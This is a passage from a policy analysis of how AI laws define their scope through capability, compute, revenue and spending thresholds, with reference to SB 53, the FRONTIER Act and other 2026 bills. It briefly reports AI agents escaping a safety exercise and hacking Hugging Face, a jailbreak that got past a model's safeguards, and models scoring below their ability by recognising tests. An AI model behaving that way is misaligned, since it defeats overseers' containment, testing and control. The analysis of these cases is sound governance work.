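Karnofsky chose these capabilities by asking whether the threat is plausible, whether reducing it would take difficult precautions, and whether the capability might emerge fairly soon. Each also had to carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than \$100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than \$10 billion. A threshold based on these criteria fits the purpose of a catastrophic-risk law much more closely than one based on a benchmark score.

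Karnofsky's last criterion is that the description should guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run in principle. For the bioweapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so developers would normally start with cheaper ones, such as written questions about laboratory work. If those tests are well designed, a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, but only a harder test can show whether a model that passes is dangerous.

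Karnofsky wrote the list as a sketch for further analysis, and several descriptions are too vague for a statute. A court would struggle to apply "dramatically" and "moderately resourced". The first tripwire is more promising because it specifies a type of user and a result.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already includes a frontier model providing "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But the law uses a compute threshold, not this ability, to decide which models it covers.

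### Three sample clauses

The differences are easier to see in actual wording. Here is one possible clause of each kind:

- **Relative:** This Act applies to any general-purpose model that scores within 10 points of the highest-scoring model on the market.
- **General:** This Act applies to any model that scores at least 150.
- **Dangerous capability:** This Act applies to any model that, with its safeguards removed, enables people without scientific training to complete a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon, if they could not do so with public sources alone.

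The scores in the first two clauses come from a fixed version of a capability index. In this example, the best model on the market scores 168, the frontier model among the test systems scores 165, and the small language model scores 152. The weather network has no score because it can't process the questions.

| System | Relative clause | General clause | Dangerous-capability clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
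| Weather network | out | out | out |
| Small language model | out | in | depends on the test |
| Frontier model | in | in | depends on the test |

The weather network is an easy case only because of how the clauses define capability. It may be the most advanced weather forecaster in existence, so a clause based on relative capability could cover it if the clause lacked the words "general-purpose" and the index. The last clause could also cover it if the clause lacked the comparison with public sources. A wind forecast might help someone decide when to release a poisonous gas, but anyone can already look one up.

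The small language model is 16 points behind the best model, so the relative clause does not cover it. The general clause does, even though the model was trained with little compute, whereas a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would leave it out. Its score is weak evidence of whether it can help with a weapon. If its teacher's texts contained no advanced biology, it may be good at programming but useless as a laboratory adviser. A model could also have a mediocre score and real skill in biology.

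A year later, the best model might score 185. The relative clause would then start at 175, and the previous year's frontier model would drop out of scope even though its abilities had not changed. The other two clauses would give the same results as before, although people might have learned in the meantime to get more out of both language models.

A specialised biology model may fall outside all three clauses. It may not be general enough for the index, and it may help only trained scientists, not the amateurs in the test. Karnofsky's tripwire for state programmes would cover it if someone could word that tripwire precisely.

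### Capability without risk, and risk without capability

Schuett's finding that capabilities alone are over-inclusive applies most clearly to the general clause. One model that scores 155 might only prepare tax returns on a company's own computers, while another with the same score might be available for anyone to download and remove its safeguards.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities reduces this problem but does not remove it. A vaccine laboratory's model might meet the threshold for bioweapons capability even though only a few vetted scientists can use it. A ban on public release would barely affect the laboratory. A duty to protect the parameters from theft would also be justified, since a thief could misuse the model. But a duty to block biology questions would make the model useless for vaccine research. Legislators would need to add conditions about access or fit each duty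 to the way the model could do harm.

Schuett also points out that some definitions count only systems that achieve their goals as AI, which would leave out a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians. That car and a bad credit scorer are dangerous because of what they can't do, so a capability threshold would be the wrong test for a law on product safety or fair lending. It suits laws about misuse and loss of control better, though an incompetent agent with access to important systems could also do serious damage.

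### Duties that have to begin before the test

Developers can't measure a model's capability until they have trained it. A law that applies only to dangerous models therefore can't be used to identify who has to be careful during training or who has to run the tests, since the test results determine whether the law applies.

One solution is to attach the duties to later steps. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the proposal also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would leave time to test the new model. Developers can also test unfinished versions during training and use the results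 to forecast the finished model's capability.

Capability thresholds work less well for harm that happens during the tests. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to an assignment. A model has to be securely contained before anyone knows how capable it is, so the duty to contain it needs another trigger, such as planned training compute. Amodei's proposal includes risk assessments before training for a similar reason.

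### Testing effort and saturated benchmarks

Test results depend on the tester as well as the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a system's capabilities increasingly come from the software around its models and the computing power used to run them. A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold could give its model few attempts and poor tools during testing. Results can also differ between versions of a model. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos Preview it first examined and the final version.

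A law can deal with much of this by prescribing the test. It could set a minimum testing budget, require the best publicly known tools and demand a new test after a substantial update. It could also set the threshold somewhat below the dangerous level, to allow for techniques that users discover later. The score still wouldn't be a permanent property of the model, but a car's measured fuel consumption also depends on the test, and regulators use it because every manufacturer has to follow the same procedure.

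Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. METR's result for Mythos was an example. This is a serious problem for a relative threshold, because a regulator would have to rank models that all score 98%, but it matters much less for a fixed one. If a law applied to models with a time horizon of at least eight hours, the whole confidence interval for Mythos, 8.5 to 55 hours, would lie above the threshold, and the regulator would not need the exact figure. A threshold of 24 hours would fall inside the interval, so a legislature that sets a high threshold has to make sure that harder tasks exist.

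### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best and currently do much of the testing, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to want low scores. This is less of a problem for the general clause, because companies advertise high scores on public benchmarks, but they don't advertise a chatbot's ability to help with bioweapons. A model may also score below its actual ability, for example because it has learned to recognise tests.

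The methods for measuring capability are also disputed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects to a proposed US framework because, it argues, there are no agreed ways to evaluate capabilities related to cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, let alone loss of control. Under that framework, a federal office would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure.

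The best reply is to have someone other than the developer do the testing. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a federal evaluation programme so that regulatory decisions rest on "empirical testing". Government testers can also find problems that developers miss. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their models in mid-2026 list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. Testers can hardly avoid working with companies on methods, since the companies have the models and much of the expertise, but a company that helps design a test doesn't have to score it.

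### Foreseeing the result

A developer can plan its training compute but can only guess how its model will do on a test of bioweapons advice, so under a capability threshold it may spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it learns which rules apply. By Schuett's standards, that is a weakness in precision and practicability. Schuett similarly argues that courts couldn't run the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, every time they had to decide whether something was AI.

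In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two AI models because of their cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using it or the related Mythos model. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the restrictions were prompted by a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which Amazon had reportedly discovered. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after the company improved its safeguards.

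No threshold for a ban had been published in advance, so the episode is better evidence against case-by-case judgement than against capability thresholds. Anthropic asked for shared standards that the government would apply consistently. A statute could name the test and the passing score, and give developers some weeks to comply after a result. Developers would still be unsure what score a model would get, but they would know the consequences of each possible result.

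### A definition maintained by CAISI

Tests change faster than statutes, so the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to leave the details to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. CAISI would consult the private sector and develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models, based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address. It would also set up a process for regular updates.

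The definition is supposed to cover models with dangerous capabilities while including only a relatively small number of models. These aims will conflict once many models are dangerous. A catastrophic-risk law should then cover all of them, perhaps with lighter duties for models whose capabilities are already common.

CAISI would also need more authority. Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but neither federal agencies nor AI companies have to listen to it. In April 2026 the White House removed its newly chosen head after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The UK's institute has almost six times as much funding. A statute could make CAISI's definition binding and require it to publish its assessments, but protecting it from political pressure over a particular company's model would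 be harder.

### Limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act

Lawmakers can also use measured capability to limit how fast models improve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers create AIs above "a specified capability level". The idea has reached Congress in the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as federal safety requirements for frontier AI that states could exceed.

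A discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes its central provision on pacing, which would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any deployment, internal or external.

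The time horizon is an obvious candidate for measuring the rate of growth. Starting from 27 hours, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 270 hours in a year. If CAISI allowed only one doubling every six months, the horizon would reach 108 hours in the same period.

Enforcing such a limit would take much better measurements than enforcing a simple threshold. The confidence interval for Mythos covered a factor of more than six, or nearly three doublings. With errors of that size, CAISI couldn't tell whether a company had doubled its model's horizon in six months or in three. METR's newer tasks should help, but a model may improve mainly at things those tasks don't measure.

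The draft's alternative, limits on inputs, would be easier to check. Officials in California have recommended something similar. According to Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state would be able to cap how much computing power a company gives to AIs that do AI research. Like other compute limits, such a cap becomes less effective as better methods get more progress out of the same chips. A regulator could use capability tests to see whether the cap was working, and lower it if it wasn't.

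Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour a threshold over a constant, general limit on growth. They want the government to specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Only a company that crossed that threshold would face incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would restrict less research than a general limit, but the threshold would have to be ready in time, and they are unsure how much automation will speed up progress.

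Hashim and colleagues think timing is also the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will have doubled five times by then, a 32-fold increase.

### The proposed ban on artificial superintelligence

The boldest capability line of 2026 comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat. Their bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, define the term in two ways, and either is enough:

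- an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified" to reach that level
- AI systems capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by bringing down or weakening the US government

The first part sets a general threshold by comparing a system with humans across a broad range of tasks. It excludes the weather network, which beats people at only one task. It may well include the frontier model, because a broad range doesn't have to cover all or even most tasks, and the definition doesn't say whether a system has to match an average adult or the best experts. Fist and Khan describe AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Even the small language model might qualify if the standard is an average adult,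 since it can summarise, translate and write simple programs.

According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill is meant to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Read literally, the first part is much too broad, because it covers a translation model that is better than most people at many language tasks, and such a model gives no reason for a ban. The bill's sponsors could instead require a system to exceed leading experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. That would be closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but it could leave out a narrower system that is just as hard to control.

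The second part of the definition covers that narrower system. It sets a threshold based on dangerous capability, which fits the purpose much better, but no one can directly test whether a system could overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to test component abilities, such as hacking, deceiving people and copying itself to other computers, and then judge whether they add up to the forbidden ability. The second part also lacks the first part's words "can easily be modified", which help when testing is weak because they prevent a developer from escaping the definition by leaving out a simple tool.

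These uncertainties matter more in a ban than in a duty to publish a safety plan. The penalties in the summary include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and US courts require criminal laws to be clearer than civil ones. A developer might also learn that it had built an illegal system only by testing it, which would discourage testing. The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. An attempt normally requires intent, so a developer who violated the ban by accident might escape them.

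Sanders and Casar can reply that companies wouldn't have to interpret the definition alone. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, and the agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage. The agency could turn the ban into specific tests before anyone resumed training, so the definition would serve mainly as an instruction to the agency. But the pause would also need a definition of "advanced AI", which the summary doesn't give.

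## Thresholds based on the size of the developer, and rules that combine several tests

A law based on the size of the developer can apply before anyone has tested the developer's next model, because the company's accounts already exist. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that US law on frontier AI should work mainly in this way. They call this entity-based regulation, and under it legislators single out large developers instead of particular models or uses. The US already regulates this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

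### Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal

Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies that make them. They therefore suggest using a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, as the trigger for legal duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the law should look at everything a developer does. For example, a company may need to protect its unpublished training methods or watch for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Neither precaution concerns the properties of a particular model. Because experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive, they think the law's main task, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public find out. A regulator that can examine the whole company will probably learn more than one that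 only sees a report on each finished model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model-based thresholds mainly because the thresholds go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. An agency could keep updating the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that to be difficult.

A spending threshold should stay useful for longer, as long as the leading companies keep spending far more than everyone else. If a company learns to train equally good models with a tenth of the computation, it will probably use the savings for larger models or more experiments, so its yearly spending stays high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, fell below $10^{26}$ operations, even though Anthropic is a large company.

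Ball and Ramakrishnan still see a role, though a smaller one, for rules about models and uses. Their proposal leaves out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, so it does not help an applicant whom a bank's credit-scoring system wrongly rejects.

### Small companies, rich companies and released models

A small company can have a dangerous model. Suppose a \$500 million training run produces the first model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, and chips don't get cheaper, training a model with the same ability would cost about \$83 million a year later, \$14 million after two years and \$2.3 million after three. A threshold of \$1 billion in yearly spending would miss most companies that could by then afford to train such a model.

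One reply is that the danger will usually appear at a large company first. The company's regulator can then warn legislators, who have a year or two to write a rule for smaller developers. This is reasonable if legislators act in time, but it makes the size test a temporary measure. Legislators might have little time, since the developer of the small language model among the test systems avoided most of the cost by training it on a stronger model's outputs.

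The opposite mistake is to cover a rich company whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A carmaker that spends \$1 billion a year on driver assistance and never trains a general-purpose model would meet a test based on AI spending alone. Requiring such a company to publish a safety plan would be a minor mistake, because it can easily afford one, but requiring it to wait for government approval would be much harder to justify.

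Legislators could exclude the carmaker by specifying what kind of AI the money has to go towards, but then they would need a good definition of AI again. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, counts spending on the development of "artificial intelligence" and takes its definition of the term from the federal version of the OECD wording. A bank's spending on logistic-regression credit scorers therefore counts. This is harmless in the FRONTIER Act because the spending test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. A law that used this spending test alone could classify a large bank as a frontier AI developer.

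Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and train the model to be better at hacking. A size-based law can require a large developer to test the model before publishing it, when testing is most useful because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But such a law places no duty on a small company that modifies a copy. SB 53 probably doesn't either, although it uses a compute threshold, because the small company didn't do the original training.

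A company might also try to escape a size threshold by splitting itself into one subsidiary that trains models and another that sells them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both prevent this by adding together the figures of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. But the FRONTIER Act's definition, apparently by mistake, covers only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a laboratory and the parent company that owns it directly are not affiliates. A court might well reject that reading, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "directly or".

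Adding up affiliates' revenue leaves out companies with looser ties to the developer. If a technology giant owns 30% of a laboratory without controlling it, the giant's revenue doesn't count towards the laboratory's total, even if the laboratory depends on the giant's money and chips.

### Revenue and spending tests

Most of the American texts with a money test also have a threshold on training compute or its cost:

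| Law or proposal | Training | Size of the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, "large frontier developer" | more than $10^{26}$ operations | more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, large tier | more than $10^{26}$ operations | over 36 months, more than \$50 million in revenue and at least \$1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act of July 2026, very large tier | more than $10^{26}$ operations | over 36 months, more than \$5 billion in revenue and at least \$10 billion in AI spending |
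| Anthropic's policy framework, June 2026 | $10^{25}$ operations | \$500 million in AI revenue or \$1 billion in research spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | more than \$100 million worth of computing | at least \$500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

SB 53 gives every frontier developer some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but only large ones have to publish a safety framework. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act used the same \$500 million threshold. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would have covered.

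Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it is a poor measure of how advanced a company's research is. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the FRONTIER Act, describes an "Ilya loophole" in the June draft that would let a company with plenty of capital but no revenue train frontier models without any duties. The name presumably refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without a product to sell.

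The FRONTIER Act tries to close this loophole with three tiers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the duties, and each tier also has those of the tiers below:

- Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government and report catastrophic risks from its models, including those it uses only internally.
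- A very large frontier developer must also retain a government-licensed organisation to assess, on a continuing basis, whether its precautions are good enough.

According to the post, roughly five companies are in the top tier. The loophole is not fully closed, although the post describes it as fixed. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spends \$5 billion in three years and earns nothing stays in the lowest tier. If it also releases nothing, it never has to publish a report on a model. It would have to report incidents and obey any emergency order, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor. Dropping the revenue condition would fix this. Requiring either revenue or spending would not work as well, because every frontier developer with \$50 million in revenue would then count as large, however little it spent.

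The period over which a law measures revenue can matter as much as the amount. Suppose a company with large research spending starts selling access to a frontier model in January 2027 and takes in \$100 million a month. Its revenue passes \$500 million in June, but SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. The FRONTIER Act's test covers the previous 36 months and applies on the first day of every month, so the company could enter the large tier on February 1, 2027.

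AI spending is harder to measure than revenue. Suppose a company buys \$2 billion worth of chips and writes off the cost over five years. Its accounts show an expense of \$400 million a year, but the FRONTIER Act's test is based on the amount paid, regardless of accounting treatment, and includes only the part attributable to developing AI. If the company attributes 60% of the purchase to training models and 40% to serving customers, \$1.2 billion counts, which is enough for the large tier. If the percentages are reversed, only \$800 million counts, which is not enough. An auditor would have to check how the company actually used the chips.

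Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a different size test, based on a company's value. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least \$1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Value determines only who grants permission, so the proposal's scope depends on the term "AI company", which Jayapal's framework doesn't define. If the term covered every company that builds AI in the OECD's sense, a supermarket chain worth \$1 billion might need Congress's approval to operate because it built a system to forecast sales.

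### The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite Politico's report that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place, require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. None of these changes concerns the size of the developer, so the July tiers remain the best guide to whom the bill would cover.

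Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer can release an advanced AI model. Schiff's announcement of December 3, 2026, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the act's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". That phrase could mean a relative threshold or one based on dangerous capabilities, which would cover different models.

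A licensing law needs a clearer threshold than a disclosure law. A developer that isn't sure whether it has to publish a report can publish one anyway. But if it isn't sure whether it needs a licence, it has to choose between delaying a product for months and risking an illegal release.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

When a law combines two tests, each test can narrow the law's scope if models must meet both, or widen it if meeting either is enough. Suppose 20 models on the market are dangerous. A compute test misses four of them, and a size test misses three others. The compute test also covers ten harmless models and the size test covers 15, including five that both tests cover.

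| Rule | Dangerous models covered, out of 20 | Harmless models covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute test alone | 16 | 10 |
| Size test alone | 17 | 15 |
| Compute and size | 13 | 5 |
| Compute or size | 20 | 20 |

If a law joins the tests with "and", it misses every dangerous model that fails at least one of them. Using "or" can catch more dangerous models, but it also covers every harmless model that meets either test. Legislators should therefore lean towards "or" for duties that are easy to meet, such as reporting incidents, and towards "and" for burdensome ones, such as waiting for a licence.

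California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, switched from joining its tests with "or" to joining them with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the bill's versions. In May 2024 the bill covered a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or with enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform similarly to a 2024 model above that line. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the second test and required that training also cost more than \$100 million.

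The new condition made no difference at first, because training above $10^{26}$ operations cost more than that anyway. But it would have raised the threshold as computing got cheaper. If one operation costs $p$ dollars, a newly trained model is covered only if its training compute exceeds

$$\max\left(10^{26},\ \frac{10^{8}}{p}\right)$$

If $10^{26}$ operations cost \$140 million, every model above the compute threshold also costs more than \$100 million, so the cost condition has no effect. If prices fall to a quarter of that, \$100 million buys about $2.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which becomes the effective threshold. A developer could then train a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, using better methods than anyone had in 2024, and the law would not cover it. The amendment protected small developers from a threshold that would gradually reach them, but it would also exempt increasingly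 capable models as prices fell.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, uses an even narrower combination of tests. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the Act would apply only to systems that cost more than \$100 million in computing to train, and a company that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous year.

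A new system may have earned nothing in the previous year, so whether the bill covers it depends on what counts as the same system. If ChatGPT remains one system when OpenAI replaces the model inside it, the earlier revenue carries over. If replacing the model creates a new system, the bill exempts that system in its first year, when people know least about its dangers.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but the bill wouldn't have covered that incident. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. It also excludes incidents in structured testing, and the hack began during an internal test. A high revenue requirement is understandable in a bill with fines of up to \$20 million a day, but this bill leaves out unreleased models, however dangerous they are.

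### The two language models under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines tests of generality, compute, revenue and spending. Suppose a startup develops the small language model from the test systems, and over the past 36 months it has earned \$20 million and spent \$60 million on AI. The frontier model's developer has earned \$8 billion and spent \$15 billion.

1. Both models are general enough to be foundation models.
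2. A frontier model must take more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and neither model does. The frontier model in the earlier example took $4.5 \times 10^{25}$, and the small language model far fewer, even with its teacher's work.
3. Every tier requires the company to be a "frontier developer", which means that it has trained, or started to train, a model that passes step 2. If neither company has done so, neither has any duties under the bill, although the second one easily meets both money tests for the top tier.

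If the second company had used $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations instead, its model would pass step 2, and its figures would put the company in the very large tier, with the duties of all three tiers. If the company had also spent \$9 billion instead of \$15 billion, it would be in the large tier and wouldn't need the continuing outside assessment.

Suppose this company then trains and releases the small language model itself. It is still a very large frontier developer, but its safety framework only has to cover "each frontier model", and the small model isn't one. The company could therefore release a small model that is good at hacking without applying the framework to it.

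The FRONTIER Act is therefore only partly entity-based. Compute determines whether a company has duties and which of its models they concern, and size determines how heavy those duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover the second company in every version of this example, as long as its yearly spending exceeded the threshold. Anthropic's framework would also cover the company at $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, since the framework's compute threshold is $10^{25}$ and the company passes the size test. None of the three covers the startup, so a law that aims to cover its model needs a capability test, joined to the other tests with "or".

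### Who can change a threshold

All of these figures will eventually need to change. The Institute for Law and AI's paper distinguishes a statutory definition, which a legislature enacts, from a regulatory one, which an agency issues. An agency usually has more expertise and can act faster. A statute takes much more political effort to pass, which gives it more democratic legitimacy and makes it harder to overturn in court. An agency's definition generally can't override the statute's, but it can fill in the details, so many laws use both.

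President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried a similar division without a statute. It defined dangerous models in general terms, told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and set a temporary threshold of $10^{26}$ operations until the department did so. Because the order was not a statute, President Trump could revoke it without a vote in Congress.

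SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, with $10^{26}$ as the default. The bill itself fixed the cost condition at \$100 million, so even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover efficient models, a model that cost \$50 million to train would still have been exempt. When a model must meet every test to be covered, a regulator that can change only one test can't always widen the law's scope.

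The FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, as with the compute threshold. This makes more sense for money than for compute, because inflation causes a fixed amount to cover smaller companies over time. At 3% inflation, \$1 billion will be worth about \$740 million in today's money after ten years. But cheaper training can let smaller companies build dangerous models, and the official couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them.

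The European Commission has a wider power over the AI Act's compute threshold. Under Article 51(3), it can use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to raise or lower the figure of $10^{25}$ operations and to add benchmarks and other indicators. Either the European Parliament or the Council can stop a change by objecting, normally within three months. This is a good compromise between speed and legitimacy, since elected politicians can block a bad figure without agreeing on a better one.

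Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so they also need to know in advance which rules will apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, any new threshold therefore takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise later. If Congress also let the official lower the compute threshold, the new figure would be out of date by the time it took effect. At a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls about 2.4-fold in 180 days. The official could allow for this by setting the figure lower from the start.

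As of October 2026, the Trump administration had not published the framework behind its system for approving new models, so it was unclear which models the system covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Officials can change an unpublished threshold quickly, but developers can't plan for it and the public can't object to it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach, which would give developers a statute to consult.

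Congress could let an agency adjust the compute threshold within a set range, which would keep most of the speed of agency updates without making the law much less predictable. For example, the agency could choose any threshold between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ operations, with $10^{25}$ as the default, and the law would apply only to companies above a certain level of AI spending. A startup below that level would know that no regulator could extend the law to it, and a large company would know the lowest threshold it might face. The agency could respond to a jump in efficiency within months, but any change beyond the range would need a vote in Congress.
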